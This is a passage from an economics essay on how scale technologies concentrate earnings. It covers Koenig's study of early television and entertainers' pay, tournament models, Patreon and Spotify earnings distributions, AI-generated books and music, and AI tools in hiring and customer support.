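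The comparison would still mislead if stations had opened where top entertainers were about to prosper anyway, but Koenig has reasons to think they didn't. The government decided which areas came first using fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom couldn't move an area up the list. In 1948, the regulator discovered a mistake in its model of how signals interfere and stopped issuing licences for four years. Several areas that were next in line had to wait, and their top entertainers saw no unusual gains, even though these areas closely resembled those that had just got stations. Doctors, engineers and managers in the areas with stations saw no unusual gains either, which makes a general local boom unlikely.

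Entertainers at the very top gained most. Each television station raised the share of local entertainers in the top 1% of American wage earners by about four percentage points, from about 4%. The threshold for that group in the 1950 census was $8,050 a year, in the dollars of the time, so many of these winners were comfortable local celebrities. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of national pay rose by about half, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of jobs between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the share of entertainers in the lowest-paid quarter of American workers grew.

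In the online appendix to his study, Koenig estimates that pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20%, with a plausible range from 5% to 35%. The share of entertainers' income that went to the top 10% grew by about a quarter, the share of the top 1% by 57%, and the share of the top 0.1% nearly doubled. The superstar model predicts this pattern of larger gains towards the top. But the census didn't record the exact pay of the highest earners, and most local markets had few entertainers, so Koenig had to assume a Pareto distribution to calculate the income shares. His counts of entertainers in the top 1% of American earners don't depend on that assumption.

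The number of working entertainers fell in every area where people could watch television, including areas with no filming of their own. The total across these areas fell by about 13%, though the true fall could have been anywhere from about 1% to about 22%. Areas that missed out on a signal because of the licence freeze had no such fall.

The local effect ended with videotape, which let stations buy recorded shows made elsewhere after 1956. By 1970, areas with early stations had no more top-earning entertainers than one would expect without those stations. Local stars lost out to national ones. Koenig gives the example of Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, who tried to become a national star and failed. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the openings of shopping malls. Koenig's comparison between areas can't measure how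 much the national stars gained, because their shows reached every area at once, so it probably captures only the early part of television's effect on pay.

The appendix also reports that top pay hardly rose in areas with only one station. Where several stations competed, the share of entertainers in the national top 1% rose by about ten percentage points, although this figure also has a wide margin of error. A lone station could reach the same homes, but it didn't need to share the proceeds with its performers because they had no other station to go to.

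Television seems to have mostly rewarded people who were already successful, rather than a new kind of performer. Koenig found 59 of the television stars listed in a 1949 yearbook in the 1940 census, and about 60% of them had already been among the best-paid tenth of wage earners. In 1949, the trade magazine Variety reported complaints that television was failing to develop its own talent. Rosen would say that television gave the most talented people a larger audience, while Adler would say that it gave a larger audience to people who already had a following. Koenig's test fits both theories because it shows that scale concentrates pay, but not why audiences choose the people they do.

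Koenig doesn't expect every technology that extends workers' reach to create superstars. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), he explains that the effect disappears where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person. Listening to two mediocre comedians, he says, is "just not nearly as rewarding as listening to one good show."

### From television to AI

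Koenig's study is a good guide to what happens when a technology lets one person serve many more customers and changes little else. An AI replica, a synthetic voice or persona that performs without taking up the real person's time, could do this for a singer or a teacher. Television's history suggests that the best-known people would gain a great deal if several companies competed to hire them, and that people in the middle would lose work. Places that produce no stars could also lose work. If a country's pupils all learned from a famous foreign teacher's replica, the country would be like a town that received television but had no studio.

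It is harder to infer the size of AI's effect from television's. Koenig's paper describes television audiences as about ten times larger than live ones, while Koenig's poster on an earlier version reports that top entertainers' audiences nearly tripled. AI can also add less to a singer's reach than to a therapist's, because a recorded song can already reach almost anyone, while a therapist still sees one patient at a time.

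The larger difference is that AI can make the song itself. Television needed performers, so the competition that ordinary entertainers faced came from other people. *Dream machine* (2026), which examines what AI means for creative workers, cites a survey by PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters. Four in five music creators in the survey worried about competition from AI-generated music. Respondents who used AI in their work reported higher earnings than those who didn't. That doesn't show that AI raised their pay, since busy, successful musicians may be more likely to try new tools.

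In Rosen's model, competition from AI can reduce the star's earnings without making human earnings more equal. In the earlier example, a million listeners would each pay $2 for the star's recording and $1 for an ordinary singer's. The star charges $1 and earns $1 million, while the ordinary singer earns nothing. If free AI music that listeners value at $1.50 becomes available, the star can charge only 50 cents and earns $500,000, but she still receives everything that listeners pay to humans. Her loss depends on listeners treating AI music as a substitute. If they want a person, as they would for a human-intrinsic good, she competes only with other people, and television is the closer comparison. In Adler's model, even a perfect substitute might not hurt her, because listeners would have no other fans of an unknown AI singer to talk to. An AI singer that became famous would have the same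 protection.

Television also arrived when entertainers could find other jobs. In Koenig's model, employment falls because performers leave once they can earn more outside entertainment. If AI had taken many of those outside jobs, fewer performers would leave, and some people who lost their jobs would take up performing. There would then be more low-paid entertainers, even if the stars earned no more than before.

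AI could therefore change four quantities, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- The scale limit. If AI lets one person serve more customers without much extra time or loss of quality, k falls and earnings become more concentrated. If buyers or the law insist on the person's own time, k stays high and pay stays closer together.
- Quality gaps. Tools that help weaker workers most reduce concentration, and tools that help the strongest most increase it. Changes in the scale limit can outweigh this. Halving a star's lead in quality from 10% to 5% cuts her lead in income from 61% to 28% at k = 0.25. If AI also lowers k to 0.1, her lead in income rises to 71%. In Adler's account, narrower gaps would matter much less.
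- The number of rivals. A few new rivals who are nearly as good as the star reduce what she can charge, and so reduce concentration if they win some of her customers. Thousands of weaker rivals who sell very little increase the measured top share. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) adds snowballing popularity, so that average returns can fall as sellers enter while a minority of products takes more and more of the demand. Machine rivals can drive out ordinary workers and reduce the star's income at the same time.
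- The size of demand. If people spend more on human work, everyone already doing it earns more, and the ratios between them stay the same. Koenig's model gives the same result when a local market gains customers from neighbouring areas. Higher pay may also attract newcomers who earn little, however, and they would raise the measured top share.

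## Tournament pay, hiring contests and crowded occupations

One singer can earn far more than an equally good rival because she won a contest and the rival lost it. Economists call this tournament pay: people are paid according to their rank against rivals, not how much they produce. Tennis prize money works this way, as do promotions, auditions and most job applications, since the employer usually picks one person and the others get nothing. AI could make it harder to tell who is best in these contests and lead more people to enter them.

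### How luck widens the gap between prizes

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen 1981) set out the standard model of such contests in the same year that Sherwin Rosen published his account of superstars. In the model, two workers each produce an amount equal to effort plus luck. Effort mostly means investment in training early in a career. Whoever produces more gets the winner's prize, W, and the other gets the loser's prize, L, however close the result.

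Suppose both workers make the same effort, so each wins half the time, and one of them considers trying slightly harder. A small amount of extra effort, x, changes the result only if she would otherwise have lost by less than x. The chance of such a narrow defeat is about g(0) × x, where g is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Extra effort therefore brings in (W − L) × g(0) × x on average, and it costs x times the marginal cost of effort, which is the cost of one more unit. Both workers keep adding effort until the gain only just covers the cost:

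(W − L) × g(0) = marginal cost of effort.

If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or 0.28 when σ is 1. To get workers to keep adding effort until another unit costs them 10, an employer must set a prize gap of 10/0.28, or about 35. When σ is 2, g(0) halves and the gap must be about 71, because extra effort improves the chance of winning by less. A tenth of a unit of extra effort raises that chance from 50% to 52.8% when σ is 1, but to only 51.4% when σ is 2.

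Competition between employers makes the average prize equal to the average value of what a worker produces. If that value is 50, the winner gets 68 and the loser 32 when σ is 1, and 85 and 15 when σ is 2. The two workers are equally skilled and try equally hard in both cases. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills do not. In their account, the president's salary gives everyone lower down a reason to work.

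The model applies best where rank is easier to observe than output, as with executives. Companies typically pay salespeople for what they sell, because sales are easy to count. AI could therefore reduce tournament pay if it made individual contributions easier to measure, or increase such pay if managers could no longer tell a worker's contribution from the machine's.

More noise leads to a wider prize gap only if someone sets the prizes and wants to maintain effort. If the gap stays at 35 while σ rises from 1 to 2, workers exert less effort, stopping when another unit costs them 5. Risk-averse workers also dislike large gaps, so an employer may have to raise average pay or accept less effort.

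### Why too many people may compete

An employer who sets too wide a pay gap will lose workers to a rival whose smaller gap lets them train less hard. Competition between employers doesn't correct the earnings gap between a star singer and an unknown one, which depends on audiences and recording technology. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that markets like the one for singers waste effort and attract too many contestants.

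Under the same condition, with a gap of 35 and σ at 1, singers practise until another unit of effort costs them 10. If listeners value the resulting improvement at only 2, that last unit wastes 8. Both singers practise equally hard, so each still wins half the time.

Too many people enter because each newcomer considers her own chance of winning and ignores how she lowers everyone else's. Suppose a contest has a single prize of $10 million, all entrants have the same chance of winning, and each gives up a job that pays $50,000. If people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings, they keep entering until those average winnings fall to $50,000. That happens at 200 entrants, who together give up $10 million in wages to compete for a prize of the same amount.

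Now suppose automation reduces pay in other jobs to $25,000, and the number of entrants rises from 200 to 400. The winner still gets $10 million, but 399 people earn nothing instead of 199. Automation elsewhere can thus make an occupation more crowded and its typical member poorer without making its star richer.

Extra contestants bring some benefit, since the best of 400 people will tend to be better than the best of 200. If talent follows a normal distribution, the best of 200 is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 400 is 2.97. That small improvement may be worth a lot if millions of people hear the winner. Frank and Cook's complaint about lost output is also weaker when machines do most other work, because the economy loses little if a clerk becomes a singer, though the 399 people who lose the contest still need an income.

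Most people are risk-averse about their livelihood. Suppose losers can make $10,000 from casual work, and each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. If other jobs pay $50,000, such a person would enter only if the chance of winning was at least 23%. The contest would attract four such people, compared with about 250 risk-neutral people. But their caution limits crowding only while other jobs pay decently. If pay in those jobs fell to $11,000, about 72 of them would enter.

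Other factors also increase entry. Frank and Cook thought that many contestants overestimate their chances, and some people like to sing. Many can also compete without giving up a job. If the entrants in the original example sang in the evenings and each gave up only $5,000 of overtime, 2,000 risk-neutral people would compete.

Entry is much slower in nursing, which requires years of training and a licence, and nurses don't compete for one big prize. Extra nurses would tend to wait for vacancies or hold down pay across the occupation, so crowding wouldn't necessarily concentrate earnings there.

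### Where displaced workers have gone so far

Call centres offer some early evidence about where people go as AI takes over parts of their work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove they caused it.

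In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs examined, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to similar work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Some of the remaining 40% or so may have gone into care or performance, but this is weak evidence of a rush into the occupations left to humans. Lower pay in ordinary office jobs could still crowd those occupations, because people would give up less income to try a career such as singing.

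Displacement is also uneven. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still expanding. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI may lower language barriers and so make labour easier to trade across countries. Some call-centre work may therefore be moving to lower-wage countries while AI automates other parts of it.

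### When anyone can write a good application

Displaced workers will usually have to apply for the jobs left to humans, and AI has already changed how well employers can choose between applicants. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the specific job. Click records showed how long applicants had spent on each proposal.

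Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, applicants spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. Those who spent longer wrote proposals with higher scores, and if they got the job, they were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. A good proposal was therefore a sign of a good worker. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

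By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15, and scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, applicants had spent less time on the ones with higher scores. Scores varied more than before, so proposals hadn't all become alike. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how much time applicants had spent.

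To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay for a job fell by 5%. More able workers tended to require higher pay, so they did worse when employers relied more on price.

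These simulated changes probably overstate what had happened by 2024, when employers still gave proposals some weight. The simulation also leaves out any effect of AI on the quality of the freelancers' work. But it shows how a noisier contest can spread work more evenly between strong and weak applicants. Employers on the site had no reason to offer larger prizes to make up for the noise, as the employer in Lazear and Rosen's model would. We would therefore expect applicants to put in less effort. The average time per application did fall from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes, although AI would have saved them time anyway.

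The contests also became more crowded. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of success fell by 55%. Freelancers who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of applications, up from 13%. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, but this was a smaller share of the applications they received.

Employers can waste applicants' time too. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, offered randomly chosen employers on an online labour market an AI-written first draft of a job post. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches didn't rise, because the extra posts came from people who were less serious about hiring. Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, argue that online job search has made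 US firms choosier and slower to fill vacancies.

### Whether reputation favours people who are already established

If employers can't trust the letter, they can look at an applicant's past work. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications on Freelancer.com from the months before and after the site introduced its writing tool in April 2023. They counted a callback when an employer started a private chat with an applicant. The link between well-tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22%. Even letters written without the tool lost about a third of their effect, presumably because employers couldn't tell them from the rest. Reputation also gained value in Galdin and Silbert's data, where a score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT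 and a $46 price cut in 2024.

This helps established freelancers get noticed, but the evidence that it helps them earn more is weaker. Cui and colleagues found no significant change in the link between reputation and final job offers, and no change in overall hiring or pay. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, hiring changed much less between groups with different reputations than between workers of different ability. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so an employer who relies on them will miss many able workers.

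The advantage could still grow, since each job brings a review that helps to win the next one. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more than a quarter of freelancers would have been willing to pay to get a job, probably to build a reputation. If reputation comes to matter more, newcomers who can afford to work for low pay at first will have an advantage over those who need the money.

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 reach different conclusions about what employers will do. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, assume that people differ in how good they can make an application look, and that this skill is unrelated to the job. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule approaches using the visible record alone. They recommend hiring people with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding written application, though fewer would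 get in that way as the differences grow. They also describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which firms reject inexperienced applicants who would have been good at the job, and a cheap intermediate test gives these applicants another chance.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that written work can remain informative but take more effort to produce. When AI makes it easier for weak applicants to imitate strong ones, the strong may have to produce much more to stand out. The extra effort can outweigh the time AI saves them, which is the kind of waste Frank and Cook described. Which outcome is more likely may depend on whether an employer has a better test. In the hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), listing AI skills helped candidates even without proof, but certificates mattered most for conventionally disadvantaged candidates.

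Many human occupations already have a test that AI can't easily take for the applicant, such as a singer's audition or a nurse's supervised shift. In Vaccari's model, enough evidence of this kind lets employers identify able applicants however good application letters become. But auditions take employers' time. A theatre that receives 400 applications and can hear only 20 singers still has to choose which 20, and if it chooses by reputation, an unknown singer may never get an audition.

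## How platforms distribute attention and earnings

A singer can put a song online without passing an audition, but whether anyone hears it depends largely on a platform, a service such as YouTube or Spotify that connects creators with audiences. Listeners copy one another, and recommendation software uses past clicks to predict what people will like, so most new attention goes to whatever is already popular. Network scientists call this preferential attachment. Popularity also builds on itself in Adler's theory of stardom, but preferential attachment lets us calculate how unequal the result will be.

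### How a small lead compounds

Suppose two equally good singers have one fan each, and every new fan chooses between them in proportion to the fans they already have. The first new fan is equally likely to pick either. Whoever gets that fan has two thirds of the total, and so a two-thirds chance of getting the next one. After thousands of fans the split settles, but a 90–10 split is as likely as an even one, and there is a one-in-five chance that one of them ends up with more than 90% of the fans. Luck matters most at the beginning, when each new fan changes the odds the most. If both singers had started with 50 fans, the final split would almost always lie between 60–40 and 40–60.

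The same process produces a power law when there are many creators and new ones keep arriving. Strauss and colleagues set out a version in which one creator joins and one new follower arrives in each period. With probability γ the follower picks a creator at random, and otherwise picks in proportion to the followers each creator already has. After t periods, a creator with x followers can therefore expect to gain

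γ/t + (1 − γ) × x/t

followers in the next period. Adding up these gains since the period j in which the creator joined gives

x = γ/(1 − γ) × [(t/j)^(1−γ) − 1].

If γ is 0.2, the average creator has one follower after 10,000 periods. The tenth creator to join can expect about 63, the hundredth about 10 and the 5,000th about 0.2, although all are equally good. The tail exponent is 1/(1 − γ), or 1.25, and the top 1% of creators hold about half of all followers. The top 1% would hold 19% if the platform steered more people to creators at random, raising γ to 0.5, and 70% if γ fell to 0.1.

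Real listeners also care what a song sounds like. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see what others had chosen. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so quality couldn't explain why a song did well in one world and badly in another.

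Visible popularity made downloads more unequal and success harder to predict, and both effects grew when the researchers made popularity more prominent. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity figures partway through. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs recovered in the long run. The songs cost nothing and no musician's income was at stake, so these experiments can't show how much of the inequality in actual music sales comes from copying.

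### What creators earn on Patreon

Few platforms disclose what creators earn. Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription for extra content, is an exception. Strauss and colleagues bought its earnings records for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so most subscribers first come across them elsewhere. The researchers kept only creators who earned more than $10 a month and used at most one outside platform. They report a sample of 104,719 creators, but the counts in their tables add up to 201,079, possibly because many creators appear in more than one year.

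Across the three years, median earnings ranged from $46 a month for creators on Twitch to $72 on Twitter/X, while mean earnings ranged from $149 to $373. For creators on YouTube, the median was 19% of the mean, compared with 79% for musicians and singers in the official US wage survey.

| Outside platform | Tail exponent, 2024 | Median monthly earnings, 2021 | Median, 2024 | Creators, 2021 | Creators, 2024 |
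|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.80 | $53 | $43 | 6,835 | 14,457 |
| Instagram | 0.84 | $69 | $53 | 14,589 | 20,876 |
| Twitch | 0.93 | $48 | $42 | 869 | 870 |
| Facebook | 0.94 | $52 | $44 | 3,068 | 2,520 |
| None (Patreon only) | 1.24 | $63 | $55 | 30,768 | 37,961 |
| Twitter/X | 1.35 | $77 | $72 | 16,576 | 23,966 |

The table converts the density exponents that Strauss and colleagues report to tail exponents. They conclude that creators' earnings are distributed more like capital income than like wages, and they quote an exponent of 1.5 for capital income. But that 1.5 is almost certainly a tail exponent already, since a density exponent of 1.5 would be far out of line with Lee and colleagues' estimate for American capital income. Most of the Patreon tail exponents are below 1.5, so the paper's comparison makes creators' earnings look more equal than they are.

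The comparison is rough even after this correction. Exponents for national income usually describe only the rich, while the power law on most of these platforms begins somewhere between $26 and $70 a month and so covers hobbyists as well as stars. On most platforms, the very highest earnings are also lower than the fitted power law predicts, so the top 1%'s actual share is smaller than the exponents suggest.

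An exponent below 1 is also too low for the model of preferential attachment to produce. Even if every follower chose by popularity, making γ 0, the tail exponent would still be 1. Either something else adds to the inequality on YouTube and Instagram, or the estimates are off. The researchers suggest that bigger creators may be better at turning viewers into paying subscribers. If attention had a tail exponent of 1 and income were proportional to attention raised to the power 1.25, the exponent for income would be 0.8, the same as YouTube's.

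The estimates may well be inaccurate, because about a third of all creators hid their earnings, and those with many paying subscribers did so most often. Strauss and colleagues estimated the missing amounts from each creator's number of members, type of content and year, because leaving these creators out would have removed much of the top of the distribution. When they tested this method on creators whose earnings they knew, the average error was $81 a month, which is more than most creators earned.

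The exponent fell between 2018 and 2024 for creators on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook, which means their earnings became more concentrated. It fell most on Instagram, from about 1.1 in 2021 to 0.84 in 2024, as the platform moved towards algorithmic recommendations. But two other estimation methods give a different figure for Instagram in 2024, and the Twitch sample for 2018 contains only 54 creators. On Twitter/X, earnings became less concentrated after 2021. The share of its creators who made adult content rose from 46% to 58% over the same period, and their fans may be more willing to pay.

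Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of algorithms from that of such changes in who uses a platform. Successful YouTubers can also live on advertising, so they may not use Patreon. The study's finding that platforms with more concentrated earnings have lower medians rests on only six groups of creators. The data are more convincing about the typical creator, whose earnings fell in all six groups after 2021. Newcomers can't fully explain the fall, since the number of creators barely changed on Twitch and fell on Facebook.

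### Whether streaming made music more unequal

Music streaming has more low earners and more stars. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, and more than 13,800 artists generated at least $100,000 each. According to Music Business Worldwide, 81,100 artists generated at least $10,000, about 1,500 at least $1 million and about 80 at least $10 million. Spotify pays this money to labels, publishers and other rights holders, who then pay the artists, so musicians receive less than these amounts.

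The counts allow a rough check on the Patreon exponents. About a sixth as many artists earn at least $100,000 as earn at least $10,000, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.77. The exponent is 0.96 between $100,000 and $1 million, and 1.27 between $1 million and $10 million. As on Patreon, earnings are extremely unequal among people who make modest amounts, and the number of artists falls faster with earnings at the top.

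The 81,100 artists who generated $10,000 or more were only 0.62% of everyone who had uploaded music to Spotify, which implies about 13 million uploaders. Even if each of those artists had generated only the minimum for their earnings bracket, their total would have been about $4.1 billion, more than a third of all payouts. If the number of artists falls smoothly as earnings rise from one bracket's threshold to the next, their share was probably above 80%.

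Earnings on Spotify have grown even for artists far below the top. According to Spotify figures cited by RouteNote, a music distributor, the 100,000th-highest-earning artist generated about $350 a decade ago and more than $7,300 in 2025. Unless total payouts grew more than twentyfold, the share going to the artist at that rank must have risen. Over the same decade, the number of artists generating $10 million rose from one to more than 80. More than a third of the artists generating $10,000 or more release their own music or started out that way, so cheap distribution has helped some people earn a meaningful amount without a record label.

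Cheap distribution therefore increased both the number of artists who earn little or nothing and the number with very large incomes, but these figures don't show whether the stars' share of the total rose. Spotify chose which figures to publish, and it has an interest in showing that many musicians do well. The top 1%'s share would also be a poor guide, because uploaders whose songs nobody plays increase the number of artists counted in the top 1%, which raises its share. The top 1% of 13 million uploaders is about 130,000 artists, including thousands who generated less than $7,300 in a year.

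### How much machine-made work displaces

AI can produce millions of such unplayed songs. Machine-made work could displace middling human creators, or its volume could push audiences towards names they already trust. AI assistants could also help people discover obscure creators they would not otherwise find.

In music, uploads have grown much faster than listening. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use software to play the tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties. If the same proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be below half a percent of all streams.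 Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so low listening there doesn't show that people dislike them. There is a hint from other services of what happens without this restriction. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track is very little, though, and the figure doesn't measure how many plays human musicians lost.

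Books provide better evidence. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Amazon disputes that releases grew this much but hasn't published its own figures, according to FlowingData (2026). Readers used the AI books less than the others. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, describes one author whose 456 titles in the sample had received a total of 37 ratings from readers.

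Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most books, so they estimated readership from the number of ratings, adjusted for the book's age. In their sample of books released from 2020 to 2025, the most-rated tenth in each category and month received about 90% of all ratings. After AI tools spread, the 100 most-read new books in a category and month were read about as much as the top 100 had been before. Books ranked below them were read more than books at the same ranks had been, because there were so many more releases.

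Authors who were active before language models have kept up their output of books without AI text, but they may be earning less. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines sales of 14,419 self-published novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran AI detection on the full text of each book. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12% of sales. By the spring of 2026, their share of sales had risen to about 20%.

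The researchers compared what books released in 2023 and in 2025 earned in their first 90 days on sale. For novels with no detected AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and was least common. Revenue fell more in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like, so trying an AI novel costs them nothing extra.

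These results are consistent with displacement but don't prove it. Readers' tastes could have shifted between genres for other reasons. Revenue per book can also fall while revenue per author holds up, if authors release more books. The paper's most dramatic figures deserve little weight. For example, the number of books selling in a quarter rose 19-fold while revenue rose ninefold, but both started from almost zero because the sample contains nothing published before 2023. The fall in revenue per book doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured it over the same length of time after each release.

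Some AI-assisted authors earn a lot. Eight books with substantial AI text, published under one pen name, earned $1.7 million before Amazon's commission. Such books could therefore create new stars as well as lower the earnings of middling authors. Still, displacement of middling creators is the best supported of the three outcomes, at least for genre fiction. There is little sign of it in music so far, perhaps partly because of Deezer's own rules.

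### Whether audiences fall back on names they trust

If readers can't tell which of a thousand new novels are any good, they might buy from an author they already know. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation when AI made application letters less informative. Deezer's survey suggests that listeners also want help choosing. In the 2025 edition, 97% of people couldn't pick out the human song in a blind test with two AI songs. In 2026, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. But a label that identifies human work helps all human musicians, not just famous ones.

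In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales-rank data, novels with no AI text made up 63% of all titles but 73% of the best-selling 5%. At the lowest point, only about 28% of the human-written novels in a genre's top 25 kept their place from one quarter to the next, whereas a retreat to familiar books should have kept the same titles at the top for longer. The figure later recovered to around 62%. By the end of the period studied, almost a third of new entrants to the top 25 had substantial AI text.

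That is some evidence against a retreat to safety, but it isn't very strong, because a popular novelist's new book often replaces their previous one, which looks like turnover even though readers have stayed loyal to the author. A better test would compare how well-known and unknown authors fared as AI books arrived. Reimers and Waldfogel come closest, and they found that authors who started before language models produced much of the better-read work. These authors may have had more skill as well as more fans, so their success doesn't show that readers had become more cautious.

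### When an AI assistant does the choosing

People increasingly let AI assistants recommend products or buy them. A listener who asks for "something good to play at dinner" may get the same answer as a million others, or one that fits their taste. Most experiments on these assistants so far concern ordinary goods and services.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked AI models to choose one of eight products in categories such as fitness watches and staplers. They shuffled the order of the products and varied their prices and ratings. A model with no preference among the products would have picked each one 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold.

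All three models favoured products with higher ratings and more reviews. If buyers leave reviews and the next assistant responds to them, popular products become more popular, much as in the model of preferential attachment. But assistants can also change the ranking. An update to Gemini moved a large share of its choices to different products. Rewriting a product's description with the help of AI raised its market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the assistant, and a little-known seller could do that as easily as a famous one.

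The models had no information about the buyer except an instruction to choose what would suit a typical person, so it's not surprising that they often made the same choice. The experiment also had no human shoppers for comparison. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with people in markets where the seller, like a mechanic, knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. When the same agents traded repeatedly, single sellers attracted the vast majority of customers, and the market became much more concentrated than in the human data. However, the sellers were also AI agents, and the buyers responded mostly to price.

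Capacity limits can prevent this kind of concentration. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), simulated AI agents chose carriers to transport freight, and in every experiment they converged on a single carrier on the first day. That carrier could handle only a limited number of loads, so within days the excess went to others, including new carriers with no ratings. Telling the agents how much capacity each carrier had left also reduced concentration. Showing them more carriers increased it, because they could then all choose the same favourite.

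AI assistants will probably concentrate earnings more among musicians than among therapists or plumbers. If every assistant recommends the same therapist, her appointments will fill up and the assistants will have to recommend others, but they can recommend the same recorded song to any number of listeners.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews the early research and concludes that demand from AI agents may be more uniform than human demand. This makes concentration on a few sellers plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether assistants prefer famous creators to unknown ones of similar quality. The evidence that AI pushes audiences towards trusted names is therefore indirect.

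There is even less evidence that assistants will help obscure creators. An assistant can search far more songs than a person can, and one that knew a listener's history might find a singer with 40 fans who suits that listener. But it would have to give the listener's taste more weight than ratings and review counts. Researchers could test this by giving assistants real listening histories and a catalogue that includes unknown musicians, then checking whether listeners keep playing what the assistants choose.

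## Whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more

AI can change the quality of people's work as well as who notices it. Pay in Rosen's model depends on gaps in quality, which AI could narrow or widen. Researchers have measured AI's effect on these gaps mostly in office work. Many found skill compression, a narrowing of performance gaps because a tool helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, while others found that stronger workers gained more.

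### Trials in which weaker workers gained most

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large US software company. The company introduced an AI tool that read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those who didn't.

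Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, and those with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that AI disrupts the work of top customer-service agents.

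The tool was trained on past chats, including those of the company's top performers, so it could pass on their habits to other agents but offered the top performers little new. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. They also seem to have learned from the tool, because agents who had used it still worked faster during outages than they had before getting it.

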